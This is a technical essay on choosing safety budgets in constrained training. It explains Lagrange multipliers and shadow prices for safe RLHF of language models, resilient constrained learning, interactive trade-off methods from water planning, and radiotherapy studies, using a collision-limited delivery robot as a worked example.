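$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tau\ln Z_\lambda - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

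Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique optimum. Adding back the constant $\lambda d$ and averaging over prompts gives the dual function,

$$D(\lambda) = \lambda d + \tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\tau}\right)\right], \qquad D'(\lambda) = d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c].$$

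The slope is the unused part of the budget, so the right $\lambda$ is the one at which average harmfulness equals $d$, or zero if the budget doesn't bind.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this dual function and proves that there is no duality gap when some policy is strictly within the limit. It also proves that the optimal $\lambda$ is unique as long as the safety score varies between responses to the same prompt. The penalised frontier therefore has no kinks like the one that gave the delivery robot two prices at a budget of 2. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the same exponential policy and adds bonuses to the scores to encourage exploration.

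### Estimating the multiplier before tuning

The expectation in $D(\lambda)$ is over responses from the reference model, which the developer already has. The developer can therefore draw many responses to each of a sample of prompts, score them with $r$ and $c$, and store the scores. For any trial $\lambda$, the developer weights each response in proportion to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\tau)$, with the weights for each prompt adding up to 1. The developer uses the weighted average of $c$ to predict how harmful the tuned model would be, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the prediction equals $d$. The same stored scores can be used to predict the multiplier for every budget.

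Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers. Answer A is safe and moderately helpful ($r=1$, $c=0$), and answer B is harmful but more helpful ($r=2$, $c=1$). The reference model gives each half the time, $\tau$ is 1 and the budget is 0.3, so at most 30% of answers may be B. The tuned model gives B with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(B) = \frac{e^{2-\lambda}}{e^{1}+e^{2-\lambda}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda-1}}.$$

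Setting this to 0.3 gives $\lambda = 1 + \ln(7/3) \approx 1.85$.

A developer who drew ten answers and got five As and five Bs would recover exactly this value. With six As and four Bs, the estimate would be 1.44. With ten Bs, no $\lambda$ would bring the predicted harmfulness down to 0.3, because reweighting can't add answers that aren't in the sample.

### Why the multiplier is not the price in helpfulness

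At a budget of $d$, the tuned model in the example gives B with probability $d$ and has an average helpfulness of $1+d$. Tightening the budget therefore lowers average helpfulness by 1 point per unit, but the multiplier at $d=0.3$ is 1.85. The other 0.85 comes from the drift penalty, which grows by $\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$ per unit of budget removed because the model moves further from the 50/50 reference.

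The optimal multiplier is the slope of the objective the developer maximises, which here includes the drift penalty. In the example, the multiplier can be larger or smaller than the price in helpfulness.

| Budget $d$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Helpfulness lost per unit of tightening | Added drift penalty per unit of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.20 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
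| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 1 | −0.41 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last row is the budget that the model would use with no limit. Tightening it slightly loses helpfulness at the same rate as everywhere else, but the multiplier there is zero because the model also moves back towards the reference, which offsets the loss in the total. A manager who went by $\lambda$ would think that the first reductions in harm lost no helpfulness and that the last ones lost more than three times as much as they do.

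One can defend reporting $\lambda$ if $\tau$ is a considered estimate of how much drift damages qualities that $r$ doesn't measure, such as fluency or accuracy. But developers usually choose $\tau$ to keep training stable. With $\tau=0.1$ in the example, the multiplier at a budget of 0.3 would be 1.08 instead of 1.85, although the model's answers would be the same.

The stored scores also contain the right price. A small increase in $\lambda$ lowers the average of $r$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)/\tau$ per unit and the average of $c$ by $\mathrm{Var}(c)/\tau$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\tau$, so the helpfulness lost per unit of budget removed is

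$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,c)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big]}.$$

This is the slope of a regression of helpfulness on harmfulness among responses to the same prompt, using the weights above. In the example, B is 1 point more helpful and 1 point more harmful than A, so the slope is 1. Unlike $\lambda$, this price can be negative, which happens when safer responses to a prompt also tend to be more helpful. A tighter limit would then also raise helpfulness.

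### Predictions against tuned models

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on Alpaca-7B, a small open model that produces both safe and unsafe answers. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the responses with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. They set each limit as a required improvement in average safety over the reference model, which is the same as setting $d$ a fixed distance below the reference model's harmfulness. They found $\lambda$ for eight such requirements, tuned one model at each $\lambda$ with a drift weight of 0.1, and measured the improvement on new prompts.

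| $\lambda$ | Predicted safety improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured interval, one of them at its edge. The other two are slightly too low, so those models were safer than predicted. The improvement in the first row is negative because the tuned model was more harmful than the reference. A weight of 0.10 was too small to offset the pull towards helpfulness.

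The first two columns trace the penalised frontier without any tuning. Adding up $\lambda$ along the curve gives the loss in the penalised objective, which is about 0.8 points when safety rises 2.6 points from −1.42 to 1.20, and about 1.4 points when it rises less than one point from 4.54 to 5.39. Each model used to check the curve took about 15 hours to tune on a single graphics card.

The estimate of $\lambda$ stabilized with about 600 prompts. The number of responses per prompt mattered more. With fewer than about 100, the estimate was too high, particularly for strict limits, probably because a small sample often contains no very safe response to a given prompt. This error would exaggerate how much reward must be given up for safety, particularly where $\lambda$ is already highest.

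The method's second weakness is that its formula describes an ideal policy, which the tuned neural network only approximates. The two models that were safer than predicted may have given up more helpfulness than the limit required, and an error in the other direction would break the limit. Adjusting $\lambda$ during tuning, as in Safe RLHF, can correct such errors in principle. But Huang and colleagues note that these iterative methods may not converge, and *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) warns that they often fail. Stored scores are good enough for a first sketch of the curve, but a final report needs prices measured on tuned models.

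Huang and colleagues' formulas allow several safety limits, each with its own multiplier, but they had suitable data for testing only one.

### More recent curves and methods

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports helpfulness–harmlessness frontiers for two newer families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3. Each curve comes from five weightings between 0.2 and 0.8, with responses scored by two judge models. Methods that prioritized harmlessness typically lost a lot of helpfulness. The weights aren't shadow prices, because the training method also changes the direction of an update when the two objectives conflict.

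The same work also compares methods by their overall win rate under a language-model judge instructed to put harmlessness first. The win rate therefore depends on how whoever wrote those instructions chose to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness. It can rank models for someone who shares that priority, but a manager who is still deciding how much helpfulness to give up needs separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

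*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the highest reward any method can gain for a given amount of drift, and compares common methods with that limit. Best-of-N, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to it. For a single objective, developers can use this limit to see how much of a shortfall is due to training. The robot benchmark tasks offered no way to do this.

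Several successors to Safe RLHF change what the multiplier can tell a developer:

- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty. The developer chooses the penalty in advance, so its size says nothing about the slope of the frontier.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high confidence. The manager then has to choose a confidence level as well as a budget, and both affect helpfulness.
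- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates so that the final policy converges, and not just an average over training. This should make the last logged multiplier more trustworthy, though it still includes the drift penalty.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and makes the trade-off while the model generates text. A developer could then measure many points on a curve without tuning a model for each.

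### What a point of helpfulness is worth

All these prices are in points of one learned score per point of another. Under both score models, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response that is 1 point more helpful should therefore be preferred in about 73% of comparisons, and one that is 2 points more helpful in about 88%. Even with this interpretation, few managers could say how many points of helpfulness they would give up to make responses 1 point less harmful.

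The zero of a score can also be arbitrary. Comparisons only involve responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. A limit of $d=-3$ could therefore mean different things for two equally good cost models. Huang and colleagues avoid this by applying the limit to the improvement over the reference model, and Dai and colleagues avoid it by using safety labels to fix the zero.

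Even with a fixed zero, an average score doesn't determine how often the model gives harmful answers. Suppose one model's responses all have $c=-3$, while another's have $c=-4$ nine times out of ten and $c=6$ the rest of the time. Both average −3, because the second model's very cautious responses to some prompts offset its dangerous responses to others. If $\sigma(c)$ is the probability that annotators call a response harmful, as Dai and colleagues assumed when training their cost model, the first model gives harmful answers about 5% of the time and the second about 12%.

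The developer can avoid this by using $\sigma(c)$ as the constraint cost, since the formulas above hold for any cost. The budget is then a predicted rate of harmful answers. But errors in the cost model can make that prediction wrong. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 86% of test responses correctly, and annotators judged 2.45% of their final model's responses harmful. If the cost model were equally accurate on safe and harmful responses, it would classify about 16% of the final model's responses as harmful. People therefore need to label a sample of responses from each tuned model on the curve.

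Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of answers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and annotators rated the final model considerably more helpful than the first. This comparison doesn't reveal a shadow price, because the first model was far below the reward–cost frontier.

The helpfulness score also needs converting. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness on some adversarial tests of helpfulness, including factual accuracy and following precise instructions. A fall in $r$ may therefore overstate the loss of useful answers. Reward models trained on both objectives often did worse than the specialised ones, which is a reason to keep two separate scores.

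Errors in the scores probably matter most at tight budgets. Huang and colleagues show that the resulting shortfall in safety is at most the cost model's error on reference responses times a factor that grows with drift. A tight budget usually requires a lot of drift, so the tuned model produces many responses of a kind whose scores nobody has checked.

Rates that people can observe are easier to judge. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports two suitable ones: the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and the share of harmless queries that the model refuses. In an invented example, tightening the budget lowers the first rate from 4% to 3% and raises the second from 5% to 8%. The two percentages have different denominators, so these changes do not establish a price of three refusals per harmful answer avoided.

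If 1% of users' requests are harmful, 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 harmless ones. The tighter budget then prevents 1 harmful answer and adds 297 refusals. If 20% of requests are harmful, it prevents 20 harmful answers and adds 240 refusals. For the same two models, the price can therefore be 297 added refusals per harmful answer avoided in a homework helper and 12 in a service that attracts a lot of misuse. The developer has to estimate the mix of requests before quoting either price.

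## Choosing a budget from stated marginal values

A price of 12 refusals per harmful answer avoided is high or low only in comparison with what someone would accept. The same goes for collisions. Suppose the manager of the delivery robots would give up at most $v$ points of return per trip to have one collision fewer per 1,000 trips. A budget is right for that manager when tightening it would sacrifice at least $v$ per unit and relaxing it would gain at most $v$ per unit:

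$$\text{price of relaxing at } d \;\le\; v \;\le\; \text{price of tightening at } d.$$

Where the frontier is smooth, the two prices are equal and the rule becomes $V'(d) = v$. On a concave frontier, any budget that satisfies the rule maximises $V(d) - vd$, the return minus the manager's valuation of the harm. For the robot, the rule gives three answers.

| Points the manager would give up per collision avoided | Value of $v$ | Best budget |
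|---|---|---|
| More than 3,000 | Above 3 | 0 |
| 500 to 3,000 | 0.5 to 3 | 2 |
| Less than 500 | Below 0.5 | 10 |

Two managers who put the harm of a collision at 600 and 2,900 points disagree almost fivefold, yet both should choose a budget of 2. At a kink, people can therefore agree on the budget without agreeing on how bad a collision is. On a nearly straight frontier, however, such as the one Spoor and colleagues measured for Button, two people whose values lie just on either side of the slope would choose budgets at opposite ends of the frontier.

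A budget of 6 is right only for a manager who values avoiding a collision at exactly 500 points, and that manager would be just as happy with any budget from 2 to 10. Someone who prefers 6 to the rest of that range probably thinks each extra collision is worse than the one before, so that $v$ rises with $d$. *A Methodology for Public-Planner Interaction in Multiobjective Project Planning and Evaluation* (McKee, Morgan and colleagues, 1981) shows this more general case for American water projects, with economic development on one axis and environmental quality on the other. An indifference curve joins the combinations a decision-maker likes equally well. The best compromise is the point where the highest attainable indifference curve touches the frontier, and the two have the same slope there.

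The rule can fail if $v$ falls as harm accumulates. Suppose bad publicity from the first collision per 1,000 trips loses the company 8 points per trip, and each further collision loses it only 0.1. At a budget of 0, allowing a collision gains 3 points and loses 8. At a budget of 10, avoiding a collision saves 0.1 points and loses 0.5. Both budgets therefore pass the test, and the manager has to compare their totals, which are 10 points per trip at a budget of 0 and 11.1 at a budget of 10.

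### Scoring trades instead of naming a value

Few managers could say what $v$ is. Haimes and Hall's surrogate worth trade-off method, published in 1974 for water planning, asks people to judge specific trades instead. The scores stand in for a value function that nobody has written down. The method has four steps:

1. The analyst picks one objective to optimise, puts limits on the others, and solves the problem for many combinations of limits. This is a budget sweep, and it produces Pareto-optimal options.
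2. At each option, the analyst reads the trade-off rates from the Lagrange multipliers.
3. The decision-maker scores each trade from −10 to +10, given the current level of every objective. A positive score means the trade is worth making, a negative score means it is not, and zero means indifference.
4. The analyst looks for the option at which every score is zero.

A score of zero means the price equals the decision-maker's marginal value, so the last step applies the rule above without anyone having to state $v$. Shamir (1983) recounts that Cohon and Marks recommended both this method and the plain sweep of limits in a 1975 review of planning techniques. They judged methods by whether they were feasible to compute, put numbers on the trade-offs, and gave people enough information to make an informed decision.

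*Decisions with Competing Objectives*, by Lindsay, Perlack and Willis, applied this approach to Boston's sewage sludge. The city had to dispose of 96,000 dry tons a year and was dumping it in the ocean. Earlier studies had mostly treated ocean dumping, incineration and spreading on land as all-or-nothing alternatives, and had favoured incineration. The paper allowed mixtures and used three objectives: net cost, expected environmental impact, and uncertainty about that impact. It measured the last two on indices.

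The analysts computed 36 options, with annual costs from $2.9 million to $3.9 million. The most expensive option had the lowest impact and the lowest uncertainty. At that option, accepting one more unit of impact would have saved only $615, while one more unit of uncertainty would have saved about $110,000. The analysts then asked three hypothetical decision-makers to score the trades, showing them the levels of the three objectives and the prices, but not how many tons went where. Because the listed options might not score exactly zero, the analysts fitted straight-line equations to the scores near zero and solved for the point where both scores were zero.

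| Decision-maker | Annual cost | Impact | Uncertainty | Saving per extra unit of impact | Saving per extra unit of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.72 million | 48.95 | 14.86 | $15,779 | $27,908 |
| 2 | $3.77 million | 47.30 | 14.24 | $11,435 | $51,403 |
| 3 | $3.73 million | 48.60 | 14.70 | $14,511 | $34,764 |

The last two columns are the values that the decision-makers' scores imply. The second decision-maker placed an 84% higher value on reducing uncertainty than the first did, but their preferred plans differ in cost by only 1.4%. Working backwards from the figures shows that all three plans dump essentially nothing in the ocean, spread between about 51,000 and 63,000 tons on land, and incinerate the rest. So three people with different values would have chosen similar mixtures, and none would have chosen incineration alone. Lindsay and colleagues call the results illustrative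 because of problems with the data.

Fitting a line to the scores is the weakest step. A score of zero has a clear meaning, but the line also assumes that a score of 6 means twice as much as a score of 3, which it doesn't. The resulting error is small on a smooth frontier if all the scores are near zero, but it can be large at a kink. For example, suppose a manager counts each collision as a loss of 1,000 points. At a budget of 1, accepting another collision gains 3,000 points, and the manager might score that trade +6. At a budget of 6, it gains 500 points, and the score might be −3. The line between these scores crosses zero at a budget of about 4.3, but the right budget is 2, where the score jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero. The analyst should look for the change of sign and then ask about tightening and relaxing the budget separately.

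Seo (1979), in *An Integrated Approach for Improving Decision-Making Processes*, proposed an alternative method that converts shadow prices directly into utilities. It treats a high price as a sign that the limit already achieves much of its purpose, so a linear formula assigns a utility of 1 to the highest price and 0 to the lowest. The decision-maker later weights the utilities of different objectives against each other. The method confuses the reward given up for safety with the value of safety. The robot's shadow price is 0.5 at both 3 and 9 collisions, so the formula would assign the same satisfaction to both, although no manager would be equally satisfied with them.

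### One round at a time

Computing every option in advance is wasteful if the decision-maker will dismiss most of them. Chankong and Haimes later made the method interactive. The analyst solves the problem for one set of limits, asks the decision-maker about the trade-offs available there, adjusts the limits in the direction the answers indicate, and repeats.

The engineers might start at a budget of 6 with the manager who values avoiding a collision at 1,000 points. They ask whether the manager would give up 500 points to avoid a collision. The manager would, so they tighten the budget to 1. They then ask whether the manager would accept one more collision for 3,000 points. The manager would, so they relax the budget to 2. The search ends there because the manager would neither give up 3,000 points to avoid a collision nor accept another for 500.

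Hawkins (2007), in *Decision-maker Trade-offs In Multiple Response Surface Optimization*, adapted the procedure to product and process design, where engineers tune settings to improve several measured qualities at once. Her 13 worked scenarios, which included problems on silicon wafers, a printing press and whey protein, took 1 to 13 rounds, with a median of 6. Six rounds with ten seeds each would take 60 training runs, compared with 250 for each frontier that Spoor and colleagues measured. But the manager has to be available between rounds, and each round of training could take days.

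Yang, Chen and Zhang (1990) find some interactive methods too indirect for people to express their preferences in practice, though they credit Haimes and Chankong's trade-off rates with helping people decide. For safety budgets, a bigger problem is that local questions can mislead when the frontier has dents. Suppose the robot has to follow a single policy on every trip, and a manager values avoiding a collision at 600 points. If the search starts from the fast policy, the next policy with fewer collisions is the detour, which loses 750 points per collision avoided, so the manager refuses and the search stops at 10 collisions. But going straight from the fast policy to the moderate one loses only 500 points per collision avoided, which the manager would have accepted. If the search had started from the moderate policy, it would have stayed there.

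### Stating the value before training

Resilient constrained learning moves the value judgement to the start and lets the training procedure find the budget. The user sets a nominal budget $d_0$, which training may exceed by an amount $u \ge 0$, and a relaxation cost $h(u)$, which is zero at $u=0$ and rises ever more steeply. Training then solves

$$\max_{u\ge 0}\; V(d_0+u) - h(u).$$

*Resilient Constrained Learning* introduced the idea for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and Ding and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. Both call the solution a resilient equilibrium, after the ecologists' term for systems that adapt to disruption. Its condition is

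$$h'(u^*) = \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is an optimal multiplier at the budget $d_0+u^*$. The last unit of relaxation gains as much return as it adds in relaxation cost. If the frontier is concave, an equilibrium exists, and there is only one if $h$ is strictly convex.

For the robot, suppose the nominal budget is 0 and $h(u)=u^2/2$, so that $h'(u)=u$. Each unit of relaxation gains 3 points up to 2 collisions, which is more than $u$, and 0.5 points beyond that, which is less than $u$. The equilibrium is therefore a budget of 2, where $h'(2)=2$ lies between the 0.5 points gained per unit of relaxing and the 3 points lost per unit of tightening. If $h(u)=\alpha u^2/2$ instead, any $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1.5 gives the same budget. Because of the kink at 2, a user can choose $\alpha$ badly and still get this budget, just as managers with different values can agree on it.

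The algorithm adds one line to the usual training procedure. After each policy update on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, it adjusts the relaxation and the multiplier:

$$u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; u + \eta\,(\lambda - h'(u))\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d_0 - u)\big).$$

The budget loosens while the multiplier exceeds the marginal relaxation cost and tightens when the multiplier is below it. Training settles when the two are equal and the policy's cost matches the relaxed budget. For the robot, the final $\lambda$ is 2, which is just the user's own marginal relaxation cost, $h'(2)$, and not either of the two shadow prices at the kink.

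Ding and colleagues prove that the average error of the basic algorithm shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. That guarantee covers only the average over training, so they also give a version that updates from predicted gradients, for which the last policy converges. Neither version requires the nominal budget to be attainable, as long as some policy stays strictly below a relaxed budget. With an ordinary multiplier, $\lambda$ would grow without bound if the budget were unattainable.

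### What the experiments found

All three experiments by Ding and colleagues start from requirements that no policy can meet. The requirements set minimum levels of a useful quantity instead of maximum costs. The relaxation cost is $\alpha u^2$, summed over the requirements if there are several.

In a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the requirement was 8 but the highest attainable level was 5.56, so training had to relax the requirement by at least 2.44. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2 or 1, both algorithms reached the solution that an exact solver had found. With $\alpha$ set to 0.03, the basic algorithm oscillated, while the predictive version still converged.

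The second experiment reuses the agent that moves between a base and two sites. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent has a total of 10 discounted steps. The requirements were 7 at one site, where each step counts as 1, and 9 at the other, where each step counts as 1.2. Meeting both would take 14.5 discounted steps. Both algorithms relaxed the requirements until a policy could meet them, and relaxed one more than the other. In the third experiment, a robot patrols three areas of a 10-by-10 grid under the same two requirements. Without relaxation, the trained policy ignored the area where it was meant to maximise its time. With relaxation and $\alpha = 0.08$, it covered all three areas and earned more reward.

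These results show that the method relaxes requirements sensibly when no policy can meet them. A budget that the robot can meet, and that someone chose deliberately, is a harder test. Suppose the manager has studied the frontier and set the nominal budget at 2. With $h(u)=u^2/2$, a small relaxation adds almost nothing to the cost, so training relaxes the budget to 2.5, where $h'(0.5)$ equals the 0.5 points gained per unit of budget. The robot then has 25% more collisions than the manager allowed and gains a quarter of a point per trip. With any purely quadratic cost, training loosens the budget whenever doing so increases the reward. The user can prevent this with a cost that starts steeply, such as $h(u)=2u+u^2/2$. Training then leaves the budget at 2, because the first extra collision would have to gain more than 2,000 points to justify relaxing it.

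With several constraints, the method relaxes the hardest ones most. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the relaxation $u=\lambda/\beta$ for a quadratic cost $\tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$ on each constraint. If the limit on injuries has a multiplier of 10 and the limit on scratched paint has a multiplier of 1, the same $\beta$ loosens the injury limit by ten times as many units. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which uses such relaxations when fine-tuning language models, also finds that a quadratic cost gives the largest relaxations to the constraints that are hardest to enforce. The hardest constraint can also be the most important, so each needs its own $\beta$.

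*Resilient Constrained Learning* gives an example from federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. The constraints kept each client's error close to the average and were relaxed most for the clients with the most examples of rare classes. The researchers ranked clients by accuracy and compared the accuracy at each rank with that at the same rank under strict constraints.

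| Images | Imbalance ratio | Ranks that improved | Largest gain (points of accuracy) | Largest loss (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Most ranks gained a little, but a few lost a lot. The researchers describe this as intended, since the method should sacrifice outliers for the majority. But the constraints were meant to protect the outliers. A city that limits collisions in every district would object for the same reason if training loosened the limit mainly in the districts where safe driving is hardest.

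Their other experiment is more favourable. It constrained an image classifier to give stable answers when images were rotated, shifted or rescaled, with no information about which of these changes the data contained. On handwritten digits with artificial shifts, accuracy was 94.64% without constraints, 93.74% with strict constraints and 95.21% with resilient ones. The resilient version did best on all five variants of the data. However, the constraints here were only a means to higher accuracy, so loosening an unhelpful one had no downside.

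*Feasible Learning* (2025) applies the approach to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with a separate constraint for each pair of preferred and rejected answers. Nobody could set that many relaxations by hand, so an automatic rule is necessary.

### Who states the value, and when

| | Surrogate worth trade-off | Resilient training |
|---|---|---|
| What the person states | Scores for specific trades | A nominal budget and a cost curve for exceeding it |
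| When | After seeing options, all at once or round by round | Before training |
| What the person knows by then | Outcomes and prices | Usually nothing about the frontier |
| Training required | Policies at several budgets | One run per seed |
| Who picks the final budget | The person | The training procedure |

The surrogate method requires the decision-maker's involvement, but in resilient training the engineer can easily write $h$ alone, and a quadratic is the convenient choice. The value of $\alpha$ then determines how many collisions the city will have, although it may look like just another training setting. McKee and colleagues complain that water planning often shut out citizens whose preferences should have counted. Pedestrians are in a similar position, since they suffer the collisions while someone at the company states the value.

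A developer can also combine the methods by using one resilient run to find a plausible budget, measuring the prices of tightening and relaxing there, and then asking the manager the two questions that end the interactive search. If the city's licence allows at most 7 collisions, the developer should also cap $u$, because a policy that exceeds the limit is illegal whatever the relaxation cost.

### Is the relaxation cost a penalty in disguise?

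A relaxation cost seems to bring back the penalty weight that budgets were meant to replace. The user again has to say how many points of reward a unit of harm is worth, without knowing what budget will result.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which shows that a linear cost, $h(u)=\gamma u$, is equivalent to a fixed penalty of $\gamma$ as long as the policy uses at least the nominal budget. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that capping the multiplier during training has the same effect as a linear relaxation cost. With a nominal budget of 0, a cap of 2 gives the robot the moderate policy and 2 collisions, while a cap of 0.4 gives it the fast policy and 10 collisions. An engineer who caps $\lambda$ to keep training stable has therefore assigned a marginal value to a collision, perhaps without realising it.

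*Resilient Constrained Learning* replies that $h$ doesn't weigh the requirements directly, because the equilibrium also depends on how difficult they are to meet. That is true of a strictly convex cost, and it makes a practical difference. Suppose someone multiplies all the robot's rewards by 10 without telling the safety team, so that the prices become 30 and 5. A fixed penalty of 2 is now below both prices, and the robot goes from 2 collisions to 10. With $h(u)=u^2/2$ it goes from 2 to only 5, because the marginal cost rises as the budget loosens. The convex cost therefore reduces the penalty's sensitivity to reward scale but doesn't remove it, whereas an ordinary budget of 2 would still give 2 collisions.

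Even with relaxation, the developer still has to choose a nominal budget. Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024) used relaxation in the forecasting experiments in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, but still searched over six constraint levels and reported the best.

The objection is weaker if the manager has read and agreed to the relaxation cost. With a budget of 0, a relaxation cost of $u^2/2$ treats an extra collision as a loss of 2,000 points when there are already 2 per 1,000 trips, and 5,000 points when there are already 5. A manager may well reply that the fifth collision is no worse than the second. The relaxation cost that matches this view is linear, and the method then reduces to a fixed penalty equal to $v$. A penalty is a good way to state a value, and the manager can use the frontier to look up the level of safety it will produce.

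## Whether seeing the frontier improves the choice

Managers who can look up shadow prices and outcomes on a frontier should choose better budgets than managers who can't, but "better" can mean several things. The manager may understand the options better and know, for example, that lowering the limit from 6 collisions to 2 loses 2 points per trip. The budget may fit the manager's values better, or the robots may hit fewer people.

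Of understanding, fit and safety, one can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a manager who would give up at most 700 points to avoid a collision has set the budget at 1. The frontier shows that avoiding a collision at that budget means giving up 3,000 points, so the manager raises the budget to 2. The manager now understands the options and has a budget that fits, but the robots have twice as many collisions. A study that measures understanding is therefore weak evidence about fit or safety.

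### Radiotherapy

Most of the evidence on choosing from a frontier comes from radiotherapy for cancer, which has to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. In ordinary planning, a specialist sets weights and dose limits, has software compute a plan, and adjusts the settings after seeing the result. The physician often first sees the doses when the plan is ready for approval, and may accept it because it meets the stated limits, even if another compromise would suit the patient better. A fleet manager who is told only that "the limit is 6" is in much the same position.

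In multicriteria radiotherapy planning, the software computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans in advance, and the user moves between them with a slider for each objective. When the user lowers the dose to the rectum, the displayed doses to the tumour and bladder change immediately.

In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment* (2015), Kierkels, Visser and colleagues had three novices plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. The novices averaged 43 minutes per plan, including about 20 with the sliders. Experienced planners had spent about 205 minutes on each conventional plan for the same patients. Two oncologists rated the plans without knowing which was which. They gave the novices' plans an average of 3.6 out of 5 for general quality and the conventional plans 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to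 chance. When they compared each patient's two plans side by side, they chose the conventional one 60% of the time.

The novices also used different software, so the study can't isolate the effect of the sliders. The ratings were also an imprecise measure of quality. The oncologists gave both sets of plans almost the same marks for sparing the saliva glands, although the novices' plans cut the average dose to the gland on the side away from the tumour from 28.1 to 23.0 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation). Kierkels and colleagues estimated that this reduction would lower the risk of a dry mouth from 27% to 19%.

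*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it matters who moves the sliders. Dosimetrists, who specialise in planning, had already used multicriteria software to plan treatments for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. The physicians who had treated these patients then made their own plans with the sliders. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing who had made which. A second physician, who had done none of the planning, also compared the prostate plans.

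| Who compared the plans | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning physicians, brain tumours | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Planning physician, prostate | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second physician, prostate | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physicians who had used the sliders preferred the dosimetrists' plans 12 times and their own 5 times. With so few cases, this may be chance. The dosimetrists could also tailor the objectives to each patient, while the physicians mostly worked from a template. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that people who choose from a frontier get what they want. The physicians seemed to understand the trade-offs better, but the evidence is remarks they made while planning, such as "that was a good deal", rather than a test of what they had learned.

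The two groups also made different choices. The physicians' prostate plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to high doses, and their brain plans allowed a higher maximum dose to the brainstem. An engineer and a safety manager might also choose different budgets from the same frontier, so a company should decide who will choose before anyone sees the frontier.

A safety budget is a single choice that governs many later trips. The nearest parallel is in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024), where the team used sliders to set the trade-off that an automatic planner would apply to future prostate patients. They set it separately for two hospitals, using 10 past patients from each, and tested it on 20 others from each. An oncologist and a dosimetrist at each hospital compared the automatic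 plans with the ones the patients had received, without knowing which was which, and preferred the automatic plan in 31 of 40 cases. The automatic plans matched the target's shape less closely, which was consistent with the preferences expressed when the team set the trade-off.

This is the best evidence that a choice made on a frontier can fit the chooser's values. The automation may explain part of the result, because the study did not test the same planner with settings chosen by trial and error. Wheeler and colleagues also checked whether a choice carries over to new cases. Switching between two settings changed the average rectal dose by 7.4 gray for the patient they had used to choose the settings, and by 8.7 gray for nine others. A robot company could run a similar check by measuring the frontier in a second city before applying the first city's budget there.

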